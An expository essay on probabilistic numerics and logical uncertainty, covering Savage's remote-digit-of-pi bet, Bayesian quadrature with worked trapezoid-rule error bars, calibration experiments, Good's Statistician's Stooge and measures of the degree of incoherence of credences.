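# What probabilistic numerics implies for bounded reasoners and logical uncertainty

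## Uncertainty about results that are already determined

Some quantities have exact values that nobody yet knows. Examples are the area under a given curve, the output of a program that is still running and a digit of pi far past the decimal point. Each follows from definitions that a person may know in full, so it can be found by calculation without further observation, but calculation takes time. Two fields of research deal with what to believe before the calculation is complete. In probabilistic numerics, a field between statistics and numerical mathematics, algorithms are designed to return a probability distribution over the answer to a numerical problem instead of a single estimate. Research on logical uncertainty, which draws on philosophy, logic and computer science, concerns what probabilities a reasoner should give to statements whose truth or falsity already follows from what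 the reasoner knows.

### The remote digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the problem its classic form in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory of personal probability, the person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage thought this wasteful and asked whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" or whether any such attempt would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty applies to logical consequence in general.

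The difficulty comes from how the theory represents ignorance. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1. To model a person's uncertainty, Bayesian philosophers and statisticians list the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and spread credence over them in non-negative amounts that sum to 1. The credence in a claim is the total for the states in which the claim holds. Rain tomorrow holds in some states and fails in others, so its credence can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A given digit of pi is the same in every state, so the claim "the digit is 7" holds either in all of them or in none. Its credence must therefore be 1 or 0, however little the person knows about pi.

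Credences that obey these rules are coherent. The best-known defence of the rules treats credences as betting prices. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim should be willing to pay 75 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The two credences sum to more than 1, and an agent who buys both tickets at these prices loses 5 dollars whether or not the claim is true.

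| Ticket | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| On the claim, for 75 dollars | +25 | −75 |
| On the negation, for 30 dollars | −30 | +70 |
| Net result | −5 | −5 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Coherent credences never expose their holder to one.

The same test counts against intermediate credences about pi. Suppose that a remote digit is 3, and that a person has a credence of 1/10 that it is 7. The person will pay 10 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars on a 7, and that ticket loses in every possible state. In the earlier case, a bookmaker only has to see that 0.75 and 0.30 add up to more than 1 to sell both tickets at a profit, without knowing anything about the claim. But a bookmaker can't reliably take money from the person who gives 1/10 to a 7 without knowing the digit, because the bookmaker can't otherwise tell which ticket to sell.

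An agent that fully met the standard would be logically omniscient, meaning it would be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to computer programs. It calls a probability assignment coherent with respect to a mathematical theory when every theorem has probability 1 and the probabilities of provably incompatible statements add. If a program halts with a given output, the record of its run is a proof that it gives that output, so a coherent assignment must give the output probability 1 before anyone runs the program. No algorithm can compute such an assignment for a theory as strong as ordinary arithmetic, so neither machines nor people can meet the standard.

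Defenders of the standard theory have several replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. One is to weaken the rules, so that a person need not have a credence in a logical truth, but any credence they do have must be 1. Savage's bettor then needs no opinion, but also has no price for the ticket. Another reply treats coherence as an ideal worth approaching even if nobody attains it. That may be right, but the ideal alone does not tell the bettor whether an hour of computing is worthwhile. Some Bayesians also value the idealization for its uses in science, where statisticians use computers to simulate an ideal reasoner and would gain nothing by simulating a forgetful one. But computers are limited too, and often stop before they finish a calculation.

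Anyone who could face Savage's bet is a bounded reasoner, meaning a person or machine with limited time, memory or computing power. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that a reasoner inside the world it thinks about must be smaller than that world, so it cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. They count logical uncertainty, the problem of combining logic with probability, among the major open problems for a theory of such reasoners.

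### Priors, posteriors and calibration

People do have intermediate credences about facts that are already determined. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks what the 10^100th digit of pi is and expects a typical reader to give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. *It's all in your head* (2026) uses a similar case, a program that computes the 10,000th binary digit of pi, as an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance.

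The usual vocabulary of learning fits these cases easily. A prior is the probability distribution that a reasoner holds before taking in some data, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Take Yuan's credences as the prior, and suppose that someone who has done the calculation reveals only that the digit is odd. The standard rule for learning, conditionalization, is

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } E)}{P(E)},$$

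where $E$ is the evidence and $X$ any claim. The five even digits drop to zero. Each odd digit rises from 1/10 to (1/10)/(1/2), which is 1/5. The sums are the same as for a ten-sided die under a cup. Probabilistic numerical methods follow this pattern too: as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes them, they place a prior on an unknown function or solution and update it as the computer evaluates the function. What remains in doubt is whether the rule has any authority here. Conditionalization is supposed to start from a coherent prior, and by the standard of the previous paragraphs a prior of 1/10 on each digit is not coherent.

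Judging how well credences work in practice requires a different standard, calibration. Credences are calibrated when about a fraction p of the claims given credence p are true. A person who gives 1/10 to "this digit is 7" at each of a thousand remote positions is calibrated if about a hundred of those digits are sevens. So credences can be calibrated without being coherent. They can also be calibrated without being very informative, since a person who had computed all thousand digits and held only credences of 0 and 1 would also be calibrated and would know far more.

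When a method returns a range of values, researchers check its coverage. Intervals that are supposed to contain the true answer with 90 per cent probability should do so in about nine problems out of ten. According to *Bayesian Methods for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), a work on the equations of fluid flow, a probabilistic method should not be taken seriously without this coverage, even if its bands look plausible on a plot.

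### Two research traditions

*A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the numerical tradition to Henri Poincaré, who in 1896 described an unknown function as a power series with normally distributed coefficients and asked for its probable value at a new point, given its values at several others. In 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine wrote that rounding errors are strictly determined by the inputs to a calculation, yet so complicated that "we best treat them as random variables". Around 1960 Albert Sul'din, in the Soviet Union, used a probability distribution over functions to show that a standard rule for estimating integrals has the smallest average squared error. In a 1972 paper, Mike Larkin made the output of the computation a distribution over the answer, centred on the usual estimate, and this approach now defines the field.

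Persi Diaconis raised the philosophical difficulty in 1988. *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo* (2019) recounts that he wrote down an explicit formula for a function and then asked what it means to "know" a function. A person can have the formula for a function and still not know its integral. Diaconis also connected a classical integration rule to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Anthony O'Hagan was among those who generalized the connection.

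Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015) brought these ideas together in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, which they described as a call to arms. They ask whether it makes sense to put a probability on the solution of a system of equations when every coefficient is known. They answer that it does, because probability also covers missing information, and a numerical method lacks information. For example, an integration routine evaluates a function at finitely many points, while an exact answer would in principle require infinitely many. The practical aim is to pass uncertainty from one stage of a long computation to the next. Ordinary error estimates are poorly suited to this because programmers use them mostly to decide when a single algorithm should stop. One weakness they point out is that many different priors lead to the same estimate with different amounts of uncertainty,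 so an accurate estimate does not show that the error bars are accurate. The programme is still active. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) is guided by the principle that stopping an algorithm early creates uncertainty which later steps should take into account.

Logicians approached the subject by assigning probabilities to sentences of a formal language. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the complete and consistent ways of settling which sentences are true. Theorems are true in all of them, so only sentences that the axioms do not decide can be uncertain. In 1967, Hacking instead proposed a theory that permits credences below 1 in logical truths. Recent work has shown that keeping Gaifman's standard limits what can be computed. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the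 Edge of Putnam's Program*, study a framework that Gaifman published with Marc Snir in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. They prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. They then weaken the framework to require probability 1 only for provable statements, which makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

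Garrabrant and colleagues work instead with programs that revise their probabilities as they run and approach coherence in the limit. Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement on its own, because a program could assign arbitrary probabilities to a computation's possible results until it finished running the computation, then jump to 0 or 1. Those probabilities would be useless to anyone who needed an estimate beforehand. Their criterion, inductive coherence, therefore also restricts the probabilities before the limit. Suppose a fast procedure lists pairs of statements that are provably equivalent, but the proofs are far too long to find. The two probabilities within each pair must get closer together as the list goes on, even though the proofs haven't been found.

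*Inductive Coherence*, a paper on logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and colleagues, opens by noting a growing interest in probabilities for the results of computations that would take too many resources to run. Its first example is the call by Hennig and colleagues for numerical methods that quantify uncertainty about their own calculations. It also cites work by Nicholas Hay and Stuart Russell on deciding which simulations to run. Logical uncertainty and probabilistic numerics share a motive, but their techniques have little in common. Garrabrant and colleagues build their probabilities from randomly chosen programs that assert logical sentences, whereas the numerical methods mostly start from Gaussian processes.

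### What practical success might show

Probabilistic numerical methods have had practical successes. Hennig and colleagues, for instance, report improved performance on problems from astronomy and photography. Such success might be taken to show that credences about already determined results are legitimate, despite the sure-loss argument. A stronger claim would be that logical uncertainty needs no special theory, because ordinary priors and conditionalization already handle it.

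One can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger, since numerical problems may be unusually easy. The functions are often smooth, so knowing a value at one point helps to predict values nearby. The methods also assume black-box access, meaning the algorithm learns about a function only by evaluating it at chosen points, even if the programmer has its formula. By contrast, the digits around a remote digit of pi don't obviously help to predict it, and a finite calculation settles it completely.

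There are five main views, which overlap in places. On the first, running a computation is ordinary Bayesian inference, so each evaluation of a function is data, like an instrument reading, and the reasoner may model the answer as unknown. On the second, credences about the answer are incoherent, but some incoherent credences are better than others, and computing can improve them. Those who think that logical uncertainty needs its own theory look for standards that a limited reasoner can meet, such as prices for logical sentences that no efficient trading strategy can exploit without limit. A fourth approach derives estimates from arguments about a problem's structure that fall short of proof, without starting from a prior over the possible answers. On the last view, which goes back to Savage's complaint about waste, credences about unfinished computations are valuable because they help the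 reasoner decide which ones are worth finishing.

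## The view that running a computation is ordinary Bayesian inference

Statisticians often put a probability distribution on a fixed quantity, such as the mass of a planet, to describe their uncertainty about it. Many researchers in probabilistic numerics think the value of an integral can be treated the same way. Critics sometimes object that the integrand, the function being integrated, is not random. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017) reply that nobody has to assume it is. They use a random variable only to represent uncertainty about the integrand, as statisticians do when they estimate a fixed parameter.

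The idea seemed obvious to several people who arrived at it. Oates and Sullivan quote Mike Larkin, who wrote in 1979 that statisticians and numerical analysts share the task of "estimating parameter values from incomplete information". John Skilling, who applied the approach to differential equations in 1992, wrote that his paper came from long exposure to Laplace's way of reasoning about probability and Cambridge University's wish that he teach some numerical analysis, and that the rest was common sense. Hennig and colleagues see a precedent in the method of least squares. Legendre published it in 1805 as a way to fit a curve to data, without mentioning probability. In 1809 Gauss derived the same method from a probabilistic model, which also gave a measure of uncertainty. Probabilistic numerics aims to give established numerical rules the same kind of derivation.

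### A prior over the integrand

Hennig and colleagues illustrate the view with the integral

$$F=\int_{-3}^{3} f(x)\,dx, \qquad f(x)=\exp\left(-\sin^2(3x)-x^2\right).$$

A computer can evaluate $f$ at almost any point in nanoseconds, but no simple formula gives $F$. Standard numerical routines put $F$ at about 1.1433, so we can compare credences with the right answer.

The reasoner begins with a prior over the whole function $f$, usually a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is defined by a mean function, which is zero here, and a covariance function $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the values at $x$ and $x'$ vary together. If two nearby points have a high covariance, evaluating $f$ at one also reduces the uncertainty at the other.

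The reasoner then evaluates $f$ at points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and obtains the values $y=(y_1,\dots,y_N)$. These observations are exact, because the computer introduces no measurement noise apart from rounding. Conditioning on them discards every function that fails to pass through all $N$ points. An integral is the limit of a weighted sum of function values, and weighted sums of jointly normal quantities are normal. So $F$ has a normal posterior distribution, with mean and variance

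$$\mu = z^{\top}K^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2 = z_0 - z^{\top}K^{-1}z.$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of prior covariances between the evaluated points, with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$. The vector $z$ holds the prior covariance between $F$ and each evaluation, $z_i=\int k(x,x_i)\,dx$, and $z_0$ is the prior variance of $F$. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the evaluations, as in most integration rules. The posterior variance is $z_0$ minus the variance that the evaluations explain. Numerical analysts use the word quadrature for estimating integrals from function values. This method is Bayesian quadrature, a term that the statistician Anthony O'Hagan popularized in 1991.

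The formula for the variance does not include the values $y$, so with a fixed prior the error bar is the same for any integrand evaluated at the same points, whether nearly flat or very irregular. As Mahsereci and Karvonen point out in their survey *Bayesian Quadrature* (2026), the variance can measure the real uncertainty only if the user also estimates features of the prior, such as its scale, from the evaluations.

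### The trapezoid rule as a posterior mean

One simple prior for how $f$ moves away from its value at −3 is the Wiener process, the standard model of Brownian motion. Over a stretch of length $h$, a Wiener path changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance $s^2h$, independently of its earlier changes, where $s$ is the scale of the process. Suppose the reasoner uses this prior and evaluates $f$ at equally spaced points from −3 to 3.

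Between two neighbouring points, the path has no tendency to bend up or down, so the posterior mean is a straight line from one known value to the next. The area under these straight lines is

$$\hat F = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \frac{f(x_i)+f(x_{i+1})}{2}\,h,$$

which is the trapezoid rule taught in introductory calculus. This is the rule that Sul'din had found to have the smallest average squared error, and that Diaconis later connected to Gaussian processes. According to Oates and Sullivan, Diaconis also asked which other classical rules have a similar derivation. Hennig and colleagues use a close relative of the Wiener process, the linear spline prior, and get the same estimate.

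The posterior also gives an error bar. At a distance $t$ into the gap between two evaluated points, the variance of $f$ is $s^2t(h-t)/h$, which is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. Uncertainty about the area in the gap also depends on how values at different places in it vary together. Integrating the covariance over the gap gives a variance of $s^2h^3/12$. Once the values at the evaluated points are known, the gaps are independent of one another, and there are $6/h$ of them. The variance of the whole integral is therefore

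$$\sigma^2=\frac{6}{h}\cdot\frac{s^2h^3}{12}=s^2\cdot\frac{6h^2}{12}.$$

The standard deviation is about $0.35s$ at a spacing of 0.5 and $0.07s$ at a spacing of 0.1. To get a number, the reasoner needs a value for $s$. A common choice is the maximum likelihood value, the one that makes the observed evaluations most probable. For a Wiener process, the maximum likelihood value of $s^2$ is the average squared change between neighbouring evaluations, divided by $h$. The table gives the results for $f$.

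| Spacing | Evaluations | Estimate of $F$ | Actual error | Fitted $s$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 1.2069 | 0.064 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 61 | 1.1433 | under 0.000001 | 0.22 | 0.016 |

With 13 evaluations the error bar is reasonable, since the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimate. With 61, the error bar is more than ten thousand times larger than the actual error. The fitted scale $s$ is a sign that something is wrong. If $f$ were a Wiener path, $s$ would settle down as the points became denser. Here it falls by half, because the squared changes in a smooth function shrink faster than the spacing between points.

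These distributions also give credences in particular mathematical claims. For instance, the definition of $f$ implies that the claim that $F$ exceeds 1.2 is false. The reasoner's credence in this claim is about 0.52 after 13 evaluations and about 0.0001 after 61.

The trapezoid rule follows from this prior, which gives the inference view some support because mathematicians developed the rule without any thought of probability. Cockayne and colleagues explain the match by the familiar theorem in decision theory that the posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error under the prior. A rule that minimizes the average squared error over Wiener paths must therefore equal the posterior mean for a Wiener prior.

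However, the match shows less about uncertainty. Mahsereci and Karvonen describe a prior that includes only polynomials of degree below $N$. The posterior mean reproduces well-known polynomial rules, including the highly accurate Gaussian quadrature, but $N$ evaluations determine the whole function, so the posterior variance is always zero. A reasoner with this prior would be certain of its answer even when the integrand was not a polynomial and the answer was wrong. Mahsereci and Karvonen also describe a construction that reproduces almost any weighted sum of evaluations and keeps the variance positive. They find it somewhat artificial because the covariance function affects the variance but not the mean.

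### When a numerical method is Bayesian

Cockayne and colleagues call a method "Bayesian" only if its output matches the posterior distribution of the quantity of interest, obtained by conditioning a prior over the unknown object on the results of the computation. In the example, the unknown object is $f$, the results are its values at the chosen points, and the quantity of interest is $F$. A method that produces any other distribution from the same prior and results may still be a probabilistic numerical method, but it is not Bayesian. Even a classical rule counts as a probabilistic numerical method, since it can be treated as putting all the probability on one number whatever the prior.

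The definition needs care because the usual form of Bayes' theorem often does not apply. Under a continuous prior, any exact list of function values has probability zero, so conditioning on it with the elementary formula would mean dividing by zero. Cockayne and colleagues instead use a more general definition of conditional probability, called disintegration, which gives an essentially unique answer under mild assumptions. They value strictly Bayesian methods partly because the output of one can serve as the input of another without losing its meaning as a statement of belief. Many methods in the field are not strictly Bayesian. Oates and Sullivan estimate that about half of the papers have methods that are at least approximately Bayesian.

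### Testing the error bars with two priors

Hennig and colleagues tested how much the error bars depend on the prior. They compared the linear spline prior with a Gaussian process whose covariance function is

$$k(x,x')=\theta^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $\theta$ sets the typical size of the function and $\lambda$ the distance over which its values stay similar. Functions drawn from this second prior are extremely smooth, whereas those drawn from the spline prior are continuous but jagged. The researchers applied both priors to two integrands. One was the smooth function $f$ above, and the other was a jagged function that they drew at random from the spline prior itself.

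| Integrand | Spline prior | Smooth prior |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function $f$ | Error bars shrink much more slowly than the error | Error bars shrink roughly in step with the error |
| Jagged function | Error bars match the error | Error bars are far too narrow |

The smooth prior also gave more accurate estimates on $f$, because $f$ really is smooth. On the jagged function, its estimates were worse than the trapezoid rule's, and its error bars did not reflect this. For a user who relies on the result, a narrow error bar around a wrong answer is usually the more dangerous of the two failures.

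Mahsereci and Karvonen ran a much larger test of the same kind. They combined five priors with five ways of choosing evaluation points and applied the resulting 25 methods to 50 smooth functions and 50 jagged ones. With up to 30 evaluations for the smooth functions and up to 50 for the jagged ones, this came to 100,000 runs. To measure calibration, they divided each error by the posterior standard deviation and averaged the result over the 50 functions. A ratio that stays near 1 as evaluations accumulate indicates good calibration. A rising ratio means the method is becoming overconfident, and a falling one means its error bars are becoming too wide.

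On the smooth functions, every prior was either well calibrated or too cautious after about ten evaluations. Priors rougher than the function gave less accurate estimates but were not overconfident. On the jagged functions, priors with matching roughness did well, and slightly smoother ones usually gave similar estimates but were somewhat overconfident. The smoothest prior was both inaccurate and poorly calibrated. It did even worse when the points were chosen at random, probably because random points leave some gaps much wider than others.

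The test favoured the methods in some respects, since all the functions had a single variable, none had jumps, and the researchers knew in advance how smooth each family was. Mahsereci and Karvonen also describe their ratio as a simple proxy for calibration. Still, the results agree with the earlier experiment and show that bad error bars usually come from an assumption about smoothness that someone could have checked.

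### Practical successes

In one of the harder applications, Hennig and colleagues considered how to work out the number of planets orbiting a star from measurements of the star's motion. Comparing models with different numbers of planets requires integrating over all the unknown features of the orbits. For a two-planet model, the integral had 19 dimensions. The researchers used synthetic data designed to resemble measurements from the Gaia satellite, and treated an estimate from a million random samples as the true answer.

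The researchers compared a Bayesian quadrature algorithm called WSABI with two Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an integral from random samples. WSABI reached a precise answer with much less computing time, not just fewer evaluations. Its prior allowed only positive integrands, which suits this problem, and it chose each new point to reduce its uncertainty about the integral. Another Bayesian method, which used a simpler prior and the same random points as plain Monte Carlo, performed about as well as plain Monte Carlo. The researchers therefore attribute much of WSABI's advantage to its choice of points. But the two Bayesian methods also had different priors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each feature contributed. WSABI is also only approximately Bayesian in the sense of Cockayne and colleagues.

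Another example in the same paper is removing blur from astronomical images. Atmospheric turbulence changes the blur from one frame to the next, and removing it requires solving a long series of similar linear systems. A standard algorithm solves each system from scratch. Hennig and colleagues instead used the posterior mean from one system as the prior mean for the next. Over a sequence of 40 systems, the initial error on each new system fell by about a factor of ten, and later systems took fewer steps to solve. Numerical analysts already recycled information this way, but had needed a specialized derivation to find the technique. On the inference view, it is the familiar practice of using an earlier posterior as the new prior. The improvement depended only on the posterior mean, though, so it would have been the same with badly calibrated error bars.

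In more recent tests by Mahsereci and Karvonen, the best combination of prior and points reduced the average relative error on smooth functions to about one part in ten million with at most 30 evaluations. Plain Monte Carlo needs about a hundred times as many samples for each tenfold gain in accuracy. *BayesSum* (2025) attributes the advantage of Bayesian quadrature over Monte Carlo to its use of the integrand's smoothness, and reports that the advantage can persist when the integrand is less smooth than the prior implies. *Prob-GParareal* (2025) introduces a method for solving differential equations that divides a long time span among several processors. In its experiments, the forecasts stayed well calibrated when the researchers stopped the algorithm before it converged. This is closer to what a bounded reasoner needs, since the error bars have to be right when the computing stops.

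The range of successful applications is still narrow. The computing time of standard Bayesian quadrature grows with the cube of the number of evaluations. The method also requires integrating the covariance function, which is possible in closed form only for certain combinations of covariance function and integration measure. Mahsereci and Karvonen conclude that, except in special cases, the method is not a serious competitor to Monte Carlo in high dimensions or where an accurate answer takes very many evaluations. It does best when each evaluation takes a long time, for example because it requires running a simulation.

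Oates and Sullivan report a more basic complaint from numerical analysts, who can often prove a strict bound on the error of a calculation, whereas a normal distribution gives some probability to errors of any size. In the worked example, $f$ is always positive, so $F$ must be positive, yet every normal posterior gives a tiny probability to negative values. Numerical analysts also ask why anyone would quantify the error of an unfinished calculation instead of finishing it. Oates and Sullivan answer that the methods are meant for problems where finishing would take more computation than describing the remaining uncertainty, or where there is a trade-off between computation and accuracy.

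### From integrals to logical uncertainty

The definition of $F$ determines its value, just as the definition of pi determines each of pi's digits. Supporters of this view can argue that if ordinary inference gives sensible credences about $F$, it should do so for other results of computation. *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) describes probabilistic numerical methods as treating numerical tasks as learning problems and solving them with the tools of Bayesian inference. Extended to logical uncertainty, this approach would treat a theorem or the output of a program as another unknown to learn about, without new rules of probability.

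The proposal changes the list of possible states to avoid the argument that credences about settled facts must be 0 or 1. In the worked example, the states are all the functions that the prior allows, and these give different values of $F$. The reasoner's credences over these states obey the probability axioms at every stage, and conditionalization applies as usual. Critics object that the reasoner had the formula for $f$ all along, and so was never in a position to regard the other functions as possible.

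The Wiener prior illustrates this tension. Wiener paths are so jagged that the prior gives probability zero to the set of differentiable functions, yet anyone who reads the formula for $f$ can tell that $f$ is smooth. Hennig and colleagues treat this as an opportunity to improve the prior. A computer usually has the integrand's source code, so a program could check how many times the function is differentiable and choose a suitable prior before it starts. They note that statisticians who study the physical world can rarely check their assumptions so directly. On this account, knowledge of the formula enters through the prior, even though the reasoner does not work out all the formula's consequences.

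A better prior may still be wrong in other ways. Mahsereci and Karvonen regard some mismatch between the prior and the integrand as inevitable outside toy examples. Estimating the scale from the evaluations helps, but it uses the same data to choose the prior and then to update it, which strict conditionalization does not allow. O'Hagan put a prior on the scale as well, which makes the posterior a Student's t distribution. This has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so it gives more probability to large errors. The prior on the scale accounts for ignorance of the scale but does not change the assumption about smoothness.

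Supporters of the view accept that the error bars, and any credence derived from them, are only as good as the prior. With 61 evaluations and the fitted scale of 0.22, the credence in the false claim that $F$ exceeds 1.2 was about 0.0001. If the reasoner had kept a scale of 1, the estimate would still have been 1.1433, but that credence would have been about 0.21.

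## The view that such credences are incoherent but can be improved

If the formula for $f$ rules out every other function, even a credence of 0.0001 in the false claim that $F$ exceeds 1.2 is incoherent. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) agree, but still recommend the calculation. They hold, as they did in a 2012 paper, that numerical methods are a good way to learn about mathematical constants, but that a credence about a constant is coherent only if it matches the truth. Calculation can make credences that don't match the truth less incoherent. Hacking, Garber and Gaifman proposed weakening the logic that credences must respect. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane decline to do so, partly because none of those proposals came with a theory of how to make decisions.

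### The Statistician's Stooge

Before giving their own proposal, they consider keeping the credences coherent by breaking the principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their credences on everything they know. The British statistician I. J. Good imagined an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who sees all the data but passes on only what the statistician has asked for, so that the statistician can avoid learning too much.

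Suppose a statistician knows pi to five decimal places, 3.14159, and wants to know the sixth. She also knows that a point chosen at random from a circle of radius $r$ lands in an inscribed square with probability

$$\frac{\text{area of square}}{\text{area of circle}}=\frac{2r^2}{\pi r^2}=\frac{2}{\pi}.$$

Because she knows pi to only five decimals, she can work out only that her own probability for this physical event lies between about 0.636618 and 0.636621. She therefore can't say whether 0.63662 is a good price for a one-dollar ticket on the square.

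The Stooge now draws random points from a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ centred on the origin, so that the inscribed square has its corners at $(\pm1,\pm1)$. A point is in the square if both its coordinates lie between −1 and 1, which the Stooge can check without knowing pi. He tells the statistician whether each point fell in a certain region, but not that the region is the inscribed square. She treats the probability $\theta$ of landing in the region as an ordinary unknown proportion and gives it a uniform prior between 0 and 1.

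In the example, the Stooge draws $10^{16}$ points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fall in the region. The statistician's posterior credence that $\theta$ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then above 0.999. The Stooge knows that $\theta$ is $2/\pi$, and for every $\theta$ in that range $2/\theta$ begins 3.141592. So he reports that she has a credence of at least 0.999 that the sixth decimal of $\pi$ is 2. The reasoning is sound, though nobody would find the digit this way, since the sampling would take nearly four months at a billion draws a second.

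The statistician has been coherent throughout, because nothing she was told fixes $\theta$. However, the Stooge needs the suppressed fact to decide whether each point counts, so the violation of the total evidence requirement has only moved from her to him. Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how she should choose, in place of the digit, a quantity that captures exactly what she does and doesn't know about pi. Her prior for $\theta$ may have little to do with her opinions about pi. Here, the uniform prior gives a credence of one half to values of $\theta$ below 0.5, which would make pi greater than 4, and only about two in a million to the values that agree with the five decimals she already knows.

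Bayesian quadrature has a similar structure, because black-box access hides the integrand's formula from the reasoner much as the Stooge hides the square. Hennig and colleagues suggest reading the source code to choose a better prior, which amounts to asking the Stooge to disclose a little more.

### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that such credences are incoherent and measure how incoherent they are. They start from a betting game devised by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A reasoner announces a price $P(X)$, called a prevision, for each uncertain quantity $X$. An opponent then chooses how many units $\alpha$ of $X$ the reasoner must buy at that price, with a negative $\alpha$ meaning that the reasoner sells. The reasoner's payoff is $\alpha(X-P(X))$. For a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true and 0 otherwise, the prevision is the reasoner's credence in the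 claim.

De Finetti's test only sorts sets of previsions into coherent and incoherent. Someone who rounds a coherent distribution to ten decimal places may fail it, as may someone who rounds to two, but it would be odd to call them equally irrational. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) therefore proposes a measure of how incoherent a set of previsions is. Its intended applications include arbitrage in financial markets and the standard practice of testing hypotheses at a fixed error rate.

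Hypothesis testing, like the numerical case, is useful and widespread but not strictly coherent. In an example from the 2019 work, a statistician always picks the best test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If a coin toss decides between a precise experiment and a noisy one, this policy misses a real effect 45.1 per cent of the time. Using a test with a 3 per cent false-alarm rate for one experiment and 7 per cent for the other, which the convention rules out, would keep the average at 5 per cent and reduce the miss rate to 44.9 per cent. The policy is therefore a mistake, but it raises the miss rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

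An opponent can make any sure loss larger by raising the stakes, so the measure divides the loss by the amount at risk, called the escrow:

$$H=\frac{\text{guaranteed loss}}{\text{escrow}}.$$

The rate of incoherence is the largest $H$ that the opponent can achieve. The escrow for a single bet can be either the reasoner's largest possible loss or the opponent's. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and the reasoner's credences in them are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 1.5. For each outcome, the opponent sells the reasoner a ticket that pays one dollar if that outcome occurs, at a price in dollars equal to the reasoner's credence.

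| Tickets sold | Reasoner's sure loss | Reasoner's total escrow | Opponent's total escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all three outcomes | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| On the first two only | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Selling all three tickets is the most damaging choice when measured by the reasoner's escrow, with a rate of 0.50/1.50, or 1/3. Leaving out the third ticket is more damaging when measured by the opponent's escrow, because it raises the rate to 0.30/0.70, or 3/7.

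Neither version works for mathematical constants. If a remote digit of pi is 3 and the reasoner has a credence of $p$ that it is 7, the reasoner's sure loss and greatest possible loss on a ticket are both $p$, so their ratio is 1 whether $p$ is 0.9 or 0.001. The opponent can't lose, so dividing by the opponent's escrow means dividing by zero.

For constants, Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a neutral escrow, equal to the size of the stake, $|\alpha|$. If $X$ is a constant $c$, an opponent who picks the right side of the bet wins $|\alpha|\,|c-P(X)|$ for certain, and the neutral rate is

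$$\frac{|\alpha|\,|c-P(X)|}{|\alpha|}=|c-P(X)|.$$

The rate is now 0.1 for a credence of 1/10 that the digit is 7, and 0.001 for a credence of 0.001.

### Extending incoherent credences

A reasoner who knows that their credences are incoherent may still have to price something new. Suppose the credences $p_1,\dots,p_n$ in a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, sum to $q$. A new ticket pays $x_1\le\dots\le x_n$ in these outcomes. Seidenfeld and colleagues define its pseudo-expectation as

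$$\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ip_i,$$

the usual formula for an expected value, applied to credences that may not be coherent. If $q=1$, the price should be $\mu$, as for any coherent reasoner. If $q>1$, any price in the range

$$\max\{x_1,\ \mu-(q-1)x_n\}\ \le\ P(X)\ \le\ \min\{x_n,\ \mu-(q-1)x_1\}$$

leaves the rate of loss, measured by the reasoner's escrow, where it was. There is a similar range for $q<1$.

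With the earlier credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, a ticket that pays 10, 20 or 30 dollars has a pseudo-expectation of 6 + 14 + 6 = 26 dollars, but the permitted range of prices is 11 to 21 dollars. If the reasoner pays 26, the opponent can also sell them 20 tickets that each pay one dollar on the first outcome and 10 that each pay one dollar on the second, for another 19 dollars. The reasoner then spends 45 dollars and gets back 30 whatever happens. They lose 15 dollars on an escrow of 35, which raises the rate of loss from 0.33 to about 0.43. At a ticket price of 21 dollars, the same combination loses 10 dollars on an escrow of 30, so the rate stays at 1/3. Dividing the pseudo-expectation by $q$, which gives about 17.33 dollars here, always produces a price inside the range.

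Bayes' rule passes the same test, and Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule!" Consider a bet on the third outcome against the first, with all money returned if the second occurs. A coherent reasoner would price it at $p_3/(p_1+p_3)$. Here that is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and this price does not raise the rate either.

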